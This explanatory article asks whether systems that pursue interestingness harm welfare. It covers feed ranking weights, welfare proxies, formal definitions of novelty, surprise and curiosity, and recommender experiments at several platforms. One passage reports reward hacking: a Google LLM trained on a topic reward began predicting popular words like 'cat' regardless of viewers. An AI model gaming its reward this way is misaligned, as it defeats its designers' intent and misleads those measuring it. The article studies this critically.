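# Do systems that pursue interestingness harm welfare? Evidence from recommender systems

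## How a feed is ranked and how welfare is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Recommenders choose what appears in the Facebook feed, on the YouTube homepage and on the For You page on X (Twitter until July 2023), and billions of people get much of their news and entertainment through them. Most recommenders rank items by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. A few aim instead for novelty, surprise or curiosity, which are distinct but overlap. All of these objectives draw on a rough idea of interestingness, which is the capacity of something to attract and reward attention.

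Are people better or worse off when engineers build a system to show them what is interesting, and would the answer hold for a far more powerful AI? The second question comes up because some AI developers have argued that a curious AI would be safe. Such an AI would have interestingness as a terminal goal, meaning it would pursue interestingness for its own sake. Money is not a terminal goal for most people, since they mostly want it for what it buys.

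Nobody can yet observe an AI that pursues interestingness, so most of the evidence comes from feeds. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what a feed's ranking increases and what researchers measured when they report that people were better or worse off.

### Gathering and scoring posts

Companies keep most of their ranking code private. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) uses company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents to describe a design that platforms share. The code X later released closely matches this design.

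Automated filters first remove posts that break the platform's rules or flag them for demotion later. Millions of posts may remain, too many to examine closely at every visit, so a fast, rough method picks around 500 candidates. On some feeds these are mostly recent posts from accounts the user follows, while on others a small model picks them. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes how Instagram's Explore page uses two neural networks, one for users and one for items, that each output an embedding (a list of numbers that works like a position on a map). Training moves a user's position close to the items the user is likely to engage with, for instance by liking them, and the nearest items become candidates. So engagement already shapes the pool before ranking begins, and experiments that only reorder the finished feed don't change that.

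Next, a larger model estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. X (2026) lists fifteen such actions in the documentation of its For You feed. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on a post, and also pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. Engineers train models like this one on records of past behaviour, and they train them for accuracy alone. Whether a reply would be a *good* thing only comes in afterwards, when the platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

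score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

The platform then ranks the posts from highest score to lowest. If the probabilities are accurate, a post's score is the number of points the platform can expect from showing it to this person.

This example uses invented numbers and two posts, a photo of a restored bicycle and a claim that the city should ban cars.

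| | Bicycle photo | Car-ban claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Probability of a report | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Score with like = 1, reply = 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Score with like = 1, reply = 10 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Score with like = 1, reply = 10, report = −100 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

With equal weights the bicycle comes first. Raise the weight on replies to 10 and the car-ban claim overtakes it, though neither the posts nor the viewer's tastes have changed. A large penalty on reports, rare as they are, puts the bicycle back on top. (Note that a reply earns its ten points whether it starts a friendship or a quarrel.)

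X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like when it ranks posts. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights that X published in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. In 2023 a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. Social Media Today listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

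*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on the August release of X's ranking code, lists negative weights of −31.2 for a block, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report. One report does not cancel 468 likes, as people concluded, and X's developers added a note explaining why. The code multiplies each weight by the probability of the action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small penalty would hardly affect the score. The weights can also change within months. By early December a like counted 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by Mick, an X user who goes through each release.

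Some platforms personalise the weights for each user. Others use software to search for the weights that most increase a single metric such as retention (whether people keep coming back), as Thorburn and colleagues report of Google and LinkedIn. Designers also revise the weights when the app changes. For example, people press a bigger like button more often, so each like means less. Platforms also add terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for probable low-quality news. "Optimizing for engagement" therefore means that engagement terms make up the core of the formula, though no real platform uses them alone. None of X's fifteen actions measures whether the viewer is glad, an hour later, to have seen the post, though "not interested" and the other complaints come closest.

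Because X scores each post separately, the top of the list can fill up with near-copies, such as ten posts about the same political row. After scoring, X therefore lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and then moves similar posts apart, as Antipov describes. This may benefit the company as well as its users. Less variety can be more engaging in the short term but still make the platform worse for people over the long term, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025).

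### What counts as better off

Welfare is how well a person's life goes. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they measure stand-ins called proxies.

The easiest proxy to collect is a satisfaction survey, which asks people whether they enjoyed a post, a session or the whole service. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, placed one survey question in participants' feeds each week during a trial of alternative rankings. People answer surveys like these while the experience is fresh, but the results leave out anyone who disliked the service enough to have already quit. A person can also rate a session highly and still regret the time they spent on it.

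Momentary mood is a finer-grained measure of welfare. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter readers how happy, angry, sad or anxious each tweet made them feel. Other researchers message people at intervals through the day to ask how they feel. Both methods record feelings that people would have forgotten by evening. But a bad mood isn't always a harm. Someone may feel angry at a report on corruption and still be right to want to read it.

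Life satisfaction is people's rating of their life as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10. It's the measure closest to what most people mean by welfare, but also the hardest for a feed to change, because health, work and family affect it far more than the order of posts on a phone. A study that changes a feed for a few weeks and finds no difference in life satisfaction has ruled out a large effect, but perhaps not a smaller one that still matters.

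Another measure is stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Economists contrast it with revealed preference, which is what people's clicks suggest they want. Milli and colleagues asked readers, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. That suggests a revealed preference for the engagement ranking, but people who linger over a post may still say afterwards that they'd rather not have seen it. Stated preference is flawed too, since people may name the posts they think they *ought* to want, or may be sincere but wrong about what is good for them.

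The same post can score differently on each measure. An angry thread might hold a reader's attention for ten minutes and worsen their mood, but leave their life satisfaction unchanged. The reader might also say they want more posts like it, out of a sense of civic duty. A finding that a feed harmed welfare is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure fell.

### Polarization and the size of an effect

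Many feed experiments measure affective polarization, which is distinct from welfare. It is the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and their warmth toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. The gap narrows if they feel warmer toward the other party or colder toward their own, so it helps to look at both ratings.

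Stray and colleagues put the average rise in the American gap at 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. They connect affective polarization with intolerance, lower social trust and worse governance, but acknowledge that other scholars find little link to political violence or to support for undemocratic norms. A drop of a few degrees is probably good for a society, but it is weaker evidence that the people whose feelings changed are living better lives.

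Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD). The SD is the usual spread of a measure across people. If adult heights in a group have an SD of 7 centimetres, an effect of 0.1 SD on height is 7 millimetres. For measures with a bell-shaped distribution, an effect of 0.5 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile, and an effect of 0.2 SD moves them to about the 58th. The trial by Stray and colleagues lowered its polarization index by about 0.03 SD, or roughly one percentile.

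Can anyone detect an effect that small? Yes, with enough people. If two groups have 5,000 members each, chance typically makes their averages differ by about 0.02 SD, so a difference of 0.04 SD begins to stand out. With 100 in each group, the difference has to reach about 0.28 SD. "Statistically significant" therefore means that chance is an unlikely explanation, and a very large study can reach significance with an effect that no participant would ever notice. (Tiny average effects can still add up over a billion users, or conceal large effects on a few of them.)

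The meaning of an effect in SD also depends on whose spread the SD describes. Milli and colleagues found that tweets in Twitter's engagement feed were 0.24 SD more partisan than those in the chronological feed, where one SD is the spread of partisanship ratings in the chronological feed. That is a difference in the feed's content, while the 0.03 SD in the other trial is a change in people's attitudes after months of use. The first number is eight times the second, but this doesn't mean that one ranking was eight times as powerful as the other.

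### How researchers test a feed

Published code isn't enough to determine how a feed affects people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained why after Twitter released its code in 2023, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Outsiders lacked the trained models, and the effects depend on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm. Even a known multiplier doesn't show how much a user's reach will change. Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but their audience could have grown by less than that or by more. Measuring these effects takes experiments and a lot of patient work.

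The most direct method is a platform A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to two versions of the feed and compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the feed, so a reliable difference between them can be attributed to the feed. The samples can be enormous, and people use the app as usual. But the company decides what to test and what to publish, and it records engagement automatically, whereas it has to survey users to learn about their welfare. The comparison also misses effects shared by both groups. For example, if a ranking rewards quarrels, people who write posts may learn to start them, and readers in both groups then see those posts.

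Researchers can use a browser extension to test rankings that no company offers, without the company's permission. Stray and colleagues used one that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items from Facebook, Reddit and X and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, delete some or add others. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. It also had to start from posts that the platforms had already selected. Although 17,095 people installed the extension, the last survey drew only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed on the traits they measured, but the groups may have differed on others.

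An audit examines what a ranking selects. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed, while an overlay hid the page. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order, so the order didn't reveal which feed a tweet came from. Because the chronological feed already reflects whom a person chose to follow, differences between the two lists point to the ranking rather than that choice. An audit can therefore show what the algorithm amplifies and how people immediately react. It can't show how months of such tweets affect people, and people think more when answering questions about twenty tweets than when scrolling past them.

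In a deactivation study, researchers pay a random group of people to stay off a platform for some weeks and compare them with people who keep using it. This is a good way to test whether the platform as a whole makes its users happier or unhappier. It shows much less about ranking objectives, because participants who leave lose the ranked feed together with their friends' messages, event invitations and the habit of reaching for the phone. They also know which group they are in, and someone who expects to feel better after a month without Facebook may report feeling better for that reason alone.

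## Novelty, surprise, curiosity and interestingness

None of the fifteen actions that X predicts for each post measures whether the post was new to the viewer, surprised them or made them curious. Engineers who want a feed to favour those qualities have to define each one precisely enough to compute it. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have proposed several definitions, and some of them conflict. Television static, for example, is extremely surprising by one definition and not surprising at all by another.

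### Novelty and surprise

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) distinguish novelty from surprise in *Novelty or Surprise?* Something is novel if the observer has no memory of anything like it, and surprising if the observer expected something else. A friend who turns up at the door when she should be in Peru is surprising but not novel. A stranger on a train is novel, but we expect to see strangers there.

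A recommender's nearest equivalent to the user's memory is the user's history, so one way to score novelty is:

novelty = distance from the item to the nearest item in the user's history

Here each item has a position on an embedding map, like the one Instagram uses to pick candidates. The designer has to decide how far back a person's history should go, since someone who hasn't heard a song this month may have heard it years ago.

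Other researchers treat novelty as rarity:

rarity = −log₂(probability of the item)

The unit is the bit, the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A film that half of all users have watched scores 1 bit, and a film that one in a thousand have watched scores about 10. But a collector of obscure films may already know the rare one well, and Barto and colleagues argue that low probability measures surprise rather than novelty. The same formula gives what is called surprisal when the probability is the one the observer would have assigned just beforehand.

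Surprisal gives an odd result for static. Suppose each frame has 100,000 pixels, each black or white at random. Every possible frame is equally unlikely, so every frame has a surprisal of 100,000 bits, and yet nobody watches static for long. The researchers Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed a different measure, Bayesian surprise, which is the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs:

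Bayesian surprise = sum over hypotheses of [new belief × log₂(new belief ÷ old belief)]

Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, use television static to explain the difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise. If a viewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the television is broken, and a frame of static makes them practically certain that it is, the Bayesian surprise is log₂(1 ÷ 0.01), or about 6.6 bits. The next frame's pixels are just as unpredictable, but they change no belief, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* includes an equation that splits surprisal into Bayesian surprise plus the uncertainty that remains once the observer has understood what is happening. For the first frame of static, those parts are 6.6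 bits and 100,000 bits.

Surprisal is still the better measure for some purposes. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, it was a good predictor of how unpredictable people found a series of sounds, and Bayesian surprise was a much poorer one. But those listeners were rating unpredictability, not interest, and static can be both unpredictable and boring.

### When people welcome a surprise

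Recommender researchers usually call surprise unexpectedness, and often measure it as an item's distance from the set of items the user would have expected. A system that recommended things at random could do well on this measure. Serendipity adds the requirement that the user finds the surprise relevant or pleasing. In its simplest form:

serendipity = unexpectedness × relevance

*What Is Serendipity?* (Binst, Michiels and Smets, 2025) reports that researchers most often define serendipity as a combination of relevance, unexpectedness and novelty. An irrelevant item scores zero, no matter how unexpected it is. But there is no standard formula, and researchers measure the parts in incompatible ways. Some compute unexpectedness from an item's unpopularity, some from its distance to the user's profile, and some ask the user. Researchers often measure relevance as similarity to the profile and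 novelty as distance from it, so a serendipitous item has to be both like and unlike what the person usually watches.

Binst and colleagues interviewed 17 people in Belgium about discoveries they had made through recommenders. They concluded that an experience is serendipitous when the user comes across something unintentionally and it feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. They label the opposite of enriching "brainrot". A refreshing item doesn't have to be new, because some participants described reconnecting with an old taste.

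Serendipity in this sense is partly defined by welfare, since content that leaves people worse off is hardly enriching. A finding that serendipitous recommendations are good for users would therefore be unsurprising. It is still an open question whether users would call items with high computed serendipity scores enriching, and most studies have relied on such scores instead of asking users.

The Wundt curve is another way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. It is shaped like an upside-down U because people respond weakly to something that barely surprises them, more strongly as surprise grows, and less again as it becomes overwhelming. Zarcone and colleagues describe a similar pattern in infants, who look longest at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex. If a recommender can estimate where each user's peak lies, it can aim for that level of surprise. But one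 peak per person is a crude model, since a jazz pianist may enjoy very strange chords and still want an ordinary thriller.

### Curiosity as a gap in knowledge

Curiosity is the wish to close a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know, a definition taken from the economist George Loewenstein's information-gap theory. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) treats curiosity as a form of deprivation, somewhat like hunger, that begins when someone notices a gap in their knowledge. He describes it as intense, short-lived and linked to impulsive behaviour, and says that satisfying it tends to disappoint.

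Curiosity is sometimes unpleasant. Noordewier (2020) reviews evidence that how it feels depends on the balance between the wish to end the discomfort of not knowing and the wish to discover something. A recommender that makes people more curious could therefore be causing either discomfort or pleasure, and we couldn't tell which from a count of clicks.

Loewenstein gave no formula. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, built one from three quantities that a recommender can compute from viewing records:

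- The information gap, *g*, is the distance on the embedding map between an item and the user's current state of knowledge.
- The surrounding context, *f*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the user has already watched near that item.
- The reference gap, *τ*, is the typical size of the gaps in the user's recent viewing.

They then stated five axioms, or basic requirements, which amount to this in words:

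1. Curiosity depends only on those three quantities. If two films match on all three, they evoke the same curiosity, even if one is famous and the other isn't.
2. Someone with no surrounding context feels no curiosity, because they can't tell that anything is missing. Curiosity also fades to nothing as the gap becomes enormous.
3. The more context someone has, the smaller the gap that makes them most curious. A film scholar may wonder how two directors treated the same scene, while a newcomer needs a bigger mystery.
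4. People with larger gaps in their viewing are most curious about larger gaps.
5. The reference gap is an average over past viewing in which recent items count for more.

Infinitely many formulas satisfy these axioms. Li and Tuzhilin add four conditions on the shape of the curve, partly to leave a recommender with as little as possible to estimate, and arrive at:

curiosity = f × exp(−(g − τ(1 − f))² ÷ 2σ²)

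This is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at a gap of τ(1 − f), with a height of *f* and a width set by σ. For example, suppose τ = 4 for a viewer, σ = 1.2, and two documentaries both lie at a gap of 2. If the viewer has watched plenty about the subject of the first (f = 0.5) and almost nothing about the subject of the second (f = 0.05), the first scores 0.50 and the second about 0.02. A measure based on distance alone would score them equally.

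To test the measure, Li and Tuzhilin asked 283 people how curious they were about each of fifteen films. The formula's correlation with reported curiosity was 0.636 when it used the gap sizes the researchers had designed into the selection. A live recommender has to compute the gaps itself, and with computed gaps the correlation was 0.598, slightly below a Wundt-curve measure (0.611) and unexpectedness (0.603). A different method of placing films on the map raised it to 0.621. Overall, the new formula predicted curiosity about as well as the older measures.

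The better evidence for it is that the peak moves with context. Curiosity was highest at a gap of 2.80 when participants had little context and at 1.87 when they had a lot. The third axiom predicts this shift, and none of the rival measures allows for it. Participants were also less curious about the films they found more novel (a correlation of −0.364). This is probably partly because the researchers deliberately included films almost unconnected to anything the participants watched, but it's still a reason not to use novelty as a proxy for curiosity.

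The formula also leaves out how useful the missing information is, which matters for welfare. Li and Tuzhilin assume that curiosity doesn't depend on usefulness, so a celebrity's secret and the symptoms of a stroke can get the same score.

### Interestingness as learning

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a definition of interestingness that applies to people and machines alike. Any observer who finds a regularity in what they have seen can describe it more briefly, or compress it. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, is a short formula that replaces long lists of observations of falling apples. Data is interesting to an observer while the observer is getting better at compressing it:

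interestingness = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Both numbers must refer to the same data. Consider someone who looks at three strings of 1,000 binary digits, with invented but realistic figures:

| String | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros, which the observer already knows | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
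| 50 random digits, repeated 20 times | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

The zeros have a very short description, but the observer knew it from the start. The coin flips have no description shorter than the string itself, so there's nothing to learn. The repeating string looks random until the observer spots the repetition, and then about 60 bits are enough to describe it, 50 for the pattern and about 10 for the instruction to repeat it. If the same string appears again, the observer saves no more bits and gets bored.

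Schmidhuber's early curious machines, from 1990, earned a reward whenever their predictions were wrong. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement in their predictions, because noise can produce wrong predictions forever.

Unlike the Wundt curve, this definition has no ideal mixture of the familiar and the strange. Interestingness depends on how fast a particular observer can learn from a particular thing. Schmidhuber gives the example of Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music, which appeals more to listeners who have studied its rules. The digits of π are a more extreme case because they look random to anyone who only counts frequencies, though a short program generates all of them.

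Schmidhuber presented his theory mainly through examples, and he suggested experiments that might test it on people. He assumed that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent later, and explicitly set aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful. The formula has no term for anyone's welfare, including the observer's.

### Suspense

People also enjoy information that teaches them nothing lasting, such as the score in a tennis match. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, model this enjoyment as a response to changes in belief. In their basic version:

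surprise = distance between the current belief and the previous one

suspense = standard deviation of the next belief

Suppose a single kick will decide a football match, and the kicker scores three times out of four. Before the kick, a fan of the kicker's team puts the chance of winning at 0.75 and knows that it is about to become 1 or 0. Suspense at this point is high, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Surprise comes after the kick and is the size of the change in the fan's estimate, which is 0.25 if the kick goes in and 0.75 if it misses. (Ely and colleagues sum over both outcomes, which multiplies each figure by about 1.4.)

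In the model, enjoyment grows less than proportionally with the amount of suspense or surprise at any one moment. A mystery novel that reveals its clues gradually is therefore more enjoyable than one that names the murderer in a single chapter, and a spoiler, which reveals everything at once, produces the least suspense and surprise possible. To create the most surprise over a career, an author must let some books end as readers expect, because readers would learn to ignore the clues if every book ended with a twist. Ely and colleagues suspect that competition for an audience makes this restraint harder, which is a reason to doubt that rival feeds would supply surprise well even if users wanted nothing else.

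There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs That Entertain*, analysed 2.8 million matches of the video game League of Legends and found signs that players like both suspense and surprise. The study examined engagement with the game but not whether players were better off. Ely and colleagues also use the model to explain why gamblers spend whole evenings in casinos when they could place one large bet and go home. Such an evening may be very suspenseful and still harm a gambler who loses the rent money.

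The audience also has to care about the outcome, but not too much. Ely and colleagues note that someone waiting to hear how an operation went doesn't want to be entertained.

### The viewer's curiosity and the machine's

Li and Tuzhilin distinguish a viewer's curiosity from what engineers call curiosity in a machine. A curious machine earns a reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict, or for learning to predict them better. Platforms do something similar when they explore, for instance by playing a new band's first song to a few thousand people to find out who likes it. The platform learns something from every listener, including those who didn't want to hear the song. With the last episode of a series, viewers badly want to know how it ends, but the platform learns almost nothing by showing it to them.

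This matters for any claim that a curious AI would be good for people. An AI that followed Schmidhuber's principle would look for whatever *it* could learn from, which people might find fascinating, tedious or dangerous, whereas a recommender using Li and Tuzhilin's formula would look for what a viewer wants to find out.

Engagement differs from both because it is a record of behaviour. Curiosity can lead to a click, but so can habit, anger or an accidental tap, and people are often curious about things they never click on. In their field trial, Li and Tuzhilin counted clicks, completed views and minutes watched, which are all measures of engagement.

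### Five test cases

The table gives rough judgments, not measurements, for a typical viewer.

| | Novelty | Bayesian surprise | Viewer's curiosity | Compression progress | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television static, after a few seconds | High by pixels, low by type | None | None | None | Low |
| A road accident | Moderate | Moderate | High | Low | High |
| A cliffhanger | Low | Low until the answer comes | High | Low | High |
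| A proof, for a mathematician | High | Often low | High | High | High, but from few people |
| A familiar insult to one's own group | Low | Low | Low | None | High |

Drivers slow down to look at an accident because they want to know what happened, although few learn much from it. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this curiosity from motivated attention, the desire to dwell on good news and ignore bad news. At an accident, the two motives conflict. A driver may look and then regret it, but a recommender that counted only the look would show them more accidents.

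A cliffhanger is close to ideal for Li and Tuzhilin's formula, since the viewer knows the characters well and is missing one small fact. It also creates suspense if the viewer expects the answer soon. But the answer may be worth very little, and a bad season finale is an example of the disappointment Loewenstein describes. Headlines that withhold a story's key fact exploit the same gap in knowledge.

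A proof can be interesting without its conclusion being surprising. A mathematician who was already 99% sure of a theorem gets only about 0.01 bits of Bayesian surprise from learning that it is true. But the proof may connect facts that had seemed unrelated and so allow a much shorter description of them, which would make it very interesting by Schmidhuber's definition. The same proof is about as interesting as static to someone with no training in mathematics, who lacks the context to understand it.

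The insult is the clearest case of engagement differing from everything else in the table. Someone who has read a hundred similar insults learns nothing from the next one, yet may well reply to it. The reply is more likely to come from a wish to answer back than from motivated attention, which should lead people to avoid things they dislike thinking about. A ranking that favours replies as heavily as X's does could push such a post up the feed, whereas one based on novelty or compression progress would be unlikely to show it. An insult of a kind the reader had never seen would be harder to exclude, because it could score well on novelty and surprise and still make the reader miserable.

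## Recommenders built to raise novelty and curiosity

Li and Tuzhilin's formula predicted how curious people said they were about a film. For a month in 2021, Li and Tuzhilin tested whether a platform should rank videos by this formula, using one of Asia's largest video-streaming services.

The platform already scored each video for relevance, an estimate of how well it matched the viewer's tastes. Li and Tuzhilin kept that score and added curiosity to it:

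score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × w × curiosity

Here α is a weight from 0 to 1 that the platform chooses, and *w* is an estimate of how strongly curiosity has driven this viewer's past engagement. So even the curiosity part of the score depends partly on engagement.

They randomly split 516,201 users between the usual ranking and the new one. With the new ranking, the share of recommendations that people clicked rose by 2.75 percentage points, and the share they watched to the end rose by 1.97 points. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation, about a quarter of the length of an average video. At about 52 recommendations per user that month, this comes to roughly 37 extra minutes of viewing per person, and the platform adopted the system.

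The trial measured only engagement, not whether viewers enjoyed the videos or were glad to have spent the time. Completed views are somewhat better evidence than clicks, because someone who clicks on a teasing title can leave as soon as the video disappoints. But people also sit through bad videos to find out how they end.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from curiosity in particular, since the comparison group's feed included nothing of the kind. Li and Tuzhilin did compare several measures on stored records, by checking how often the item a person chose appeared in a system's top ten. On data from the review site Yelp, it appeared 41% of the time with relevance alone, 49% with relevance plus a measure of variety-seeking, and 51% with relevance plus curiosity. Most of the improvement there came from adding *some* departure from the user's habits. On data from the video platform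 Youku, the curiosity formula had a much bigger lead.

The average also conceals a large difference between age groups. The effect on clicks was 11.46 points larger for users under 30 than for users who hadn't given their age, and 13.84 points smaller for users over 60. Fewer than a quarter of users were over 60 and the average gain was only 2.75 points, so the oldest group almost certainly clicked less than they would have with the ordinary feed. Li and Tuzhilin conclude that the method "can backfire" with people who prefer familiar content. (Fewer clicks might mean that these viewers were annoyed, or that they found something better to do.)

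### Google's exploration experiments

Exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain, is hard to evaluate with an ordinary A/B test. Suppose exploration helps an unknown cook's video find an audience. The video now has a record of likes, so the usual ranking starts to recommend it to the comparison group too. Both groups benefit, so the test shows no difference from this benefit, even though only the exploration group had to watch the videos that turned out to be unappealing.

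Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this problem on a Google short-video platform by splitting the videos as well as the users. For instance, 5% of users might see only one 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users only a different 5%. All of a creator's videos went into the same group. In one group, the feed reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for these slots, and the researchers measured how it performed without them.

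Exploration increased the number of both modest successes and major hits by roughly half. Within three months, 48% more videos passed 10,000 positive interactions, 51% more passed a million and 54% more passed 10 million.

These numbers measure how videos fared, and viewers might not have benefited. To link video supply to viewer satisfaction, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from each user for four weeks. They tracked "satisfied daily active users", the number of people who used the app that day and had interactions that a model predicted they would rate as satisfying in a survey. The more videos they hid, the further this number fell, and the drop grew over the four weeks. They infer that a larger supply of discoverable videos would satisfy more people. That's plausible, but hiding a random share of all videos, including old favourites, isn't the opposite of adding little-known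 ones.

A six-week test gave more direct evidence. A ranking model normally uses its best estimate of the chance that a viewer will finish a video. The exploring version instead used a random draw from the range of plausible values. In a made-up example, the model estimates 60% for one video, give or take 2 points, and 50% for a newer one, give or take 15. The newer video then ranks higher about one time in four. Showing it to viewers narrows its range, so later draws stay closer to the estimate, which rises if viewers like the video.

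The number of satisfied daily active users rose over the six weeks, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. This is the best evidence from Google that exploration pleases viewers, because the satisfaction metric is based in some way on survey answers. But a model predicts most of those answers, and the number of satisfied users falls whenever someone spends a day without the app, even if they're happier for it.

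### What Google has reported since

Google's more recent experiments use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to guess what else a viewer might like. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues gave an LLM two of a viewer's interests and had it predict a new one. Some predictions had no logical connection to what the viewer already watched, and these made the recommendations less relevant and satisfying.

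The engineers then tried to train the LLM directly on a reward for topics that viewers responded well to. It soon began to predict popular words such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys" repeatedly, whatever the viewer's interests. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Separating the two goals worked. One LLM proposed five times as many new topics as the feed needed, and another, trained on viewers' reactions, picked the best of them. Viewers responded well to more of the videos, though the recommendations were slightly less novel. The team measured "user satisfaction" by watch activity and the number of active users.

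Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, counted a video as serendipitous if it shared a broad topic with the video the viewer had just watched but had a different narrow topic, such as a video about sourdough after one about pizza. Their evidence for greater satisfaction came from a live test of more than 30 days, in which more people engaged for over ten minutes a day and people engaged with a wider variety of videos. The ten-minute measure would also count someone who meant to look for two minutes but stayed for eleven.

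In June 2026 Google reported very small effects from having an LLM write a short description of each viewer's interests and suggest new topics related to each one (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*). Watch time rose by 0.04%, or about a second and a half for someone who watches an hour a day. The number of active users rose by 0.03%, and the number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04%.

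Viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch a suggestion from the new topics than one from their existing interests. The platform's ranking had shown the new-topic videos 41% less often, however, so the ones it did show were probably the most promising, which weakens the result as evidence for novelty. The team also surveyed thousands of users, and 71% expressed a strong interest in more videos on the topic the LLM had named. Those topics came from videos they had already watched, so their answers are weak evidence that they welcomed anything new.

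### How much novelty people want

Adding novelty can reduce engagement as well as raise it. *An Industrial Framework for Personalized Serendipitous Recommendation in E-commerce* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of adding novelty that the Chinese shopping site JD.com tested in early 2023. One version showed every shopper the same amount of products from unfamiliar categories. The other predicted, at intervals during each visit, whether the shopper would click more if the next batch contained novel items. The table compares both with the site's existing ranking.

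| | Same novelty for everyone | Novelty timed to the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Novel items shown | +10.57% | +3.23% |
| Novel items clicked | +3.98% | +1.38% |
| Items browsed per visit | +1.16% | +0.54% |
| Clicks per user | −0.80% | +0.80% |

When everyone was shown the same amount of novelty, people scrolled further but clicked less, perhaps because they were looking for something they wanted. A company that measured only scrolling would have counted this as an improvement. The timed version did better on clicks, but it also showed far fewer novel items, so the gain may have come partly from the reduced novelty rather than the timing. JD.com's engineers describe clicks as user satisfaction, and although they set out to relieve boredom, they didn't ask users whether they were bored.

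Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, did ask people how they felt. More than 3,000 users of the Chinese shopping app Taobao each saw one product and rated it on statements such as "The item recommended to me is a pleasant surprise". One of four algorithms, assigned at random, had picked the product:

- a bestseller algorithm, which showed everyone the most-clicked product
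- a relevance algorithm, which used the clicks of similar shoppers
- a novelty algorithm, which looked in categories outside the user's history
- a serendipity algorithm, which also looked there but used the order of people's clicks to keep the item relevant

Among the 2,348 people whose answers were usable, the serendipity algorithm produced the highest satisfaction and the bestseller the lowest. The relevance and novelty algorithms did about equally well. People also found the bestseller the most unexpected of the four, presumably because it had nothing to do with them. This is a good reason to ask people whether they were surprised, since a measure based on rarity would give the most-clicked product the lowest score on the site.

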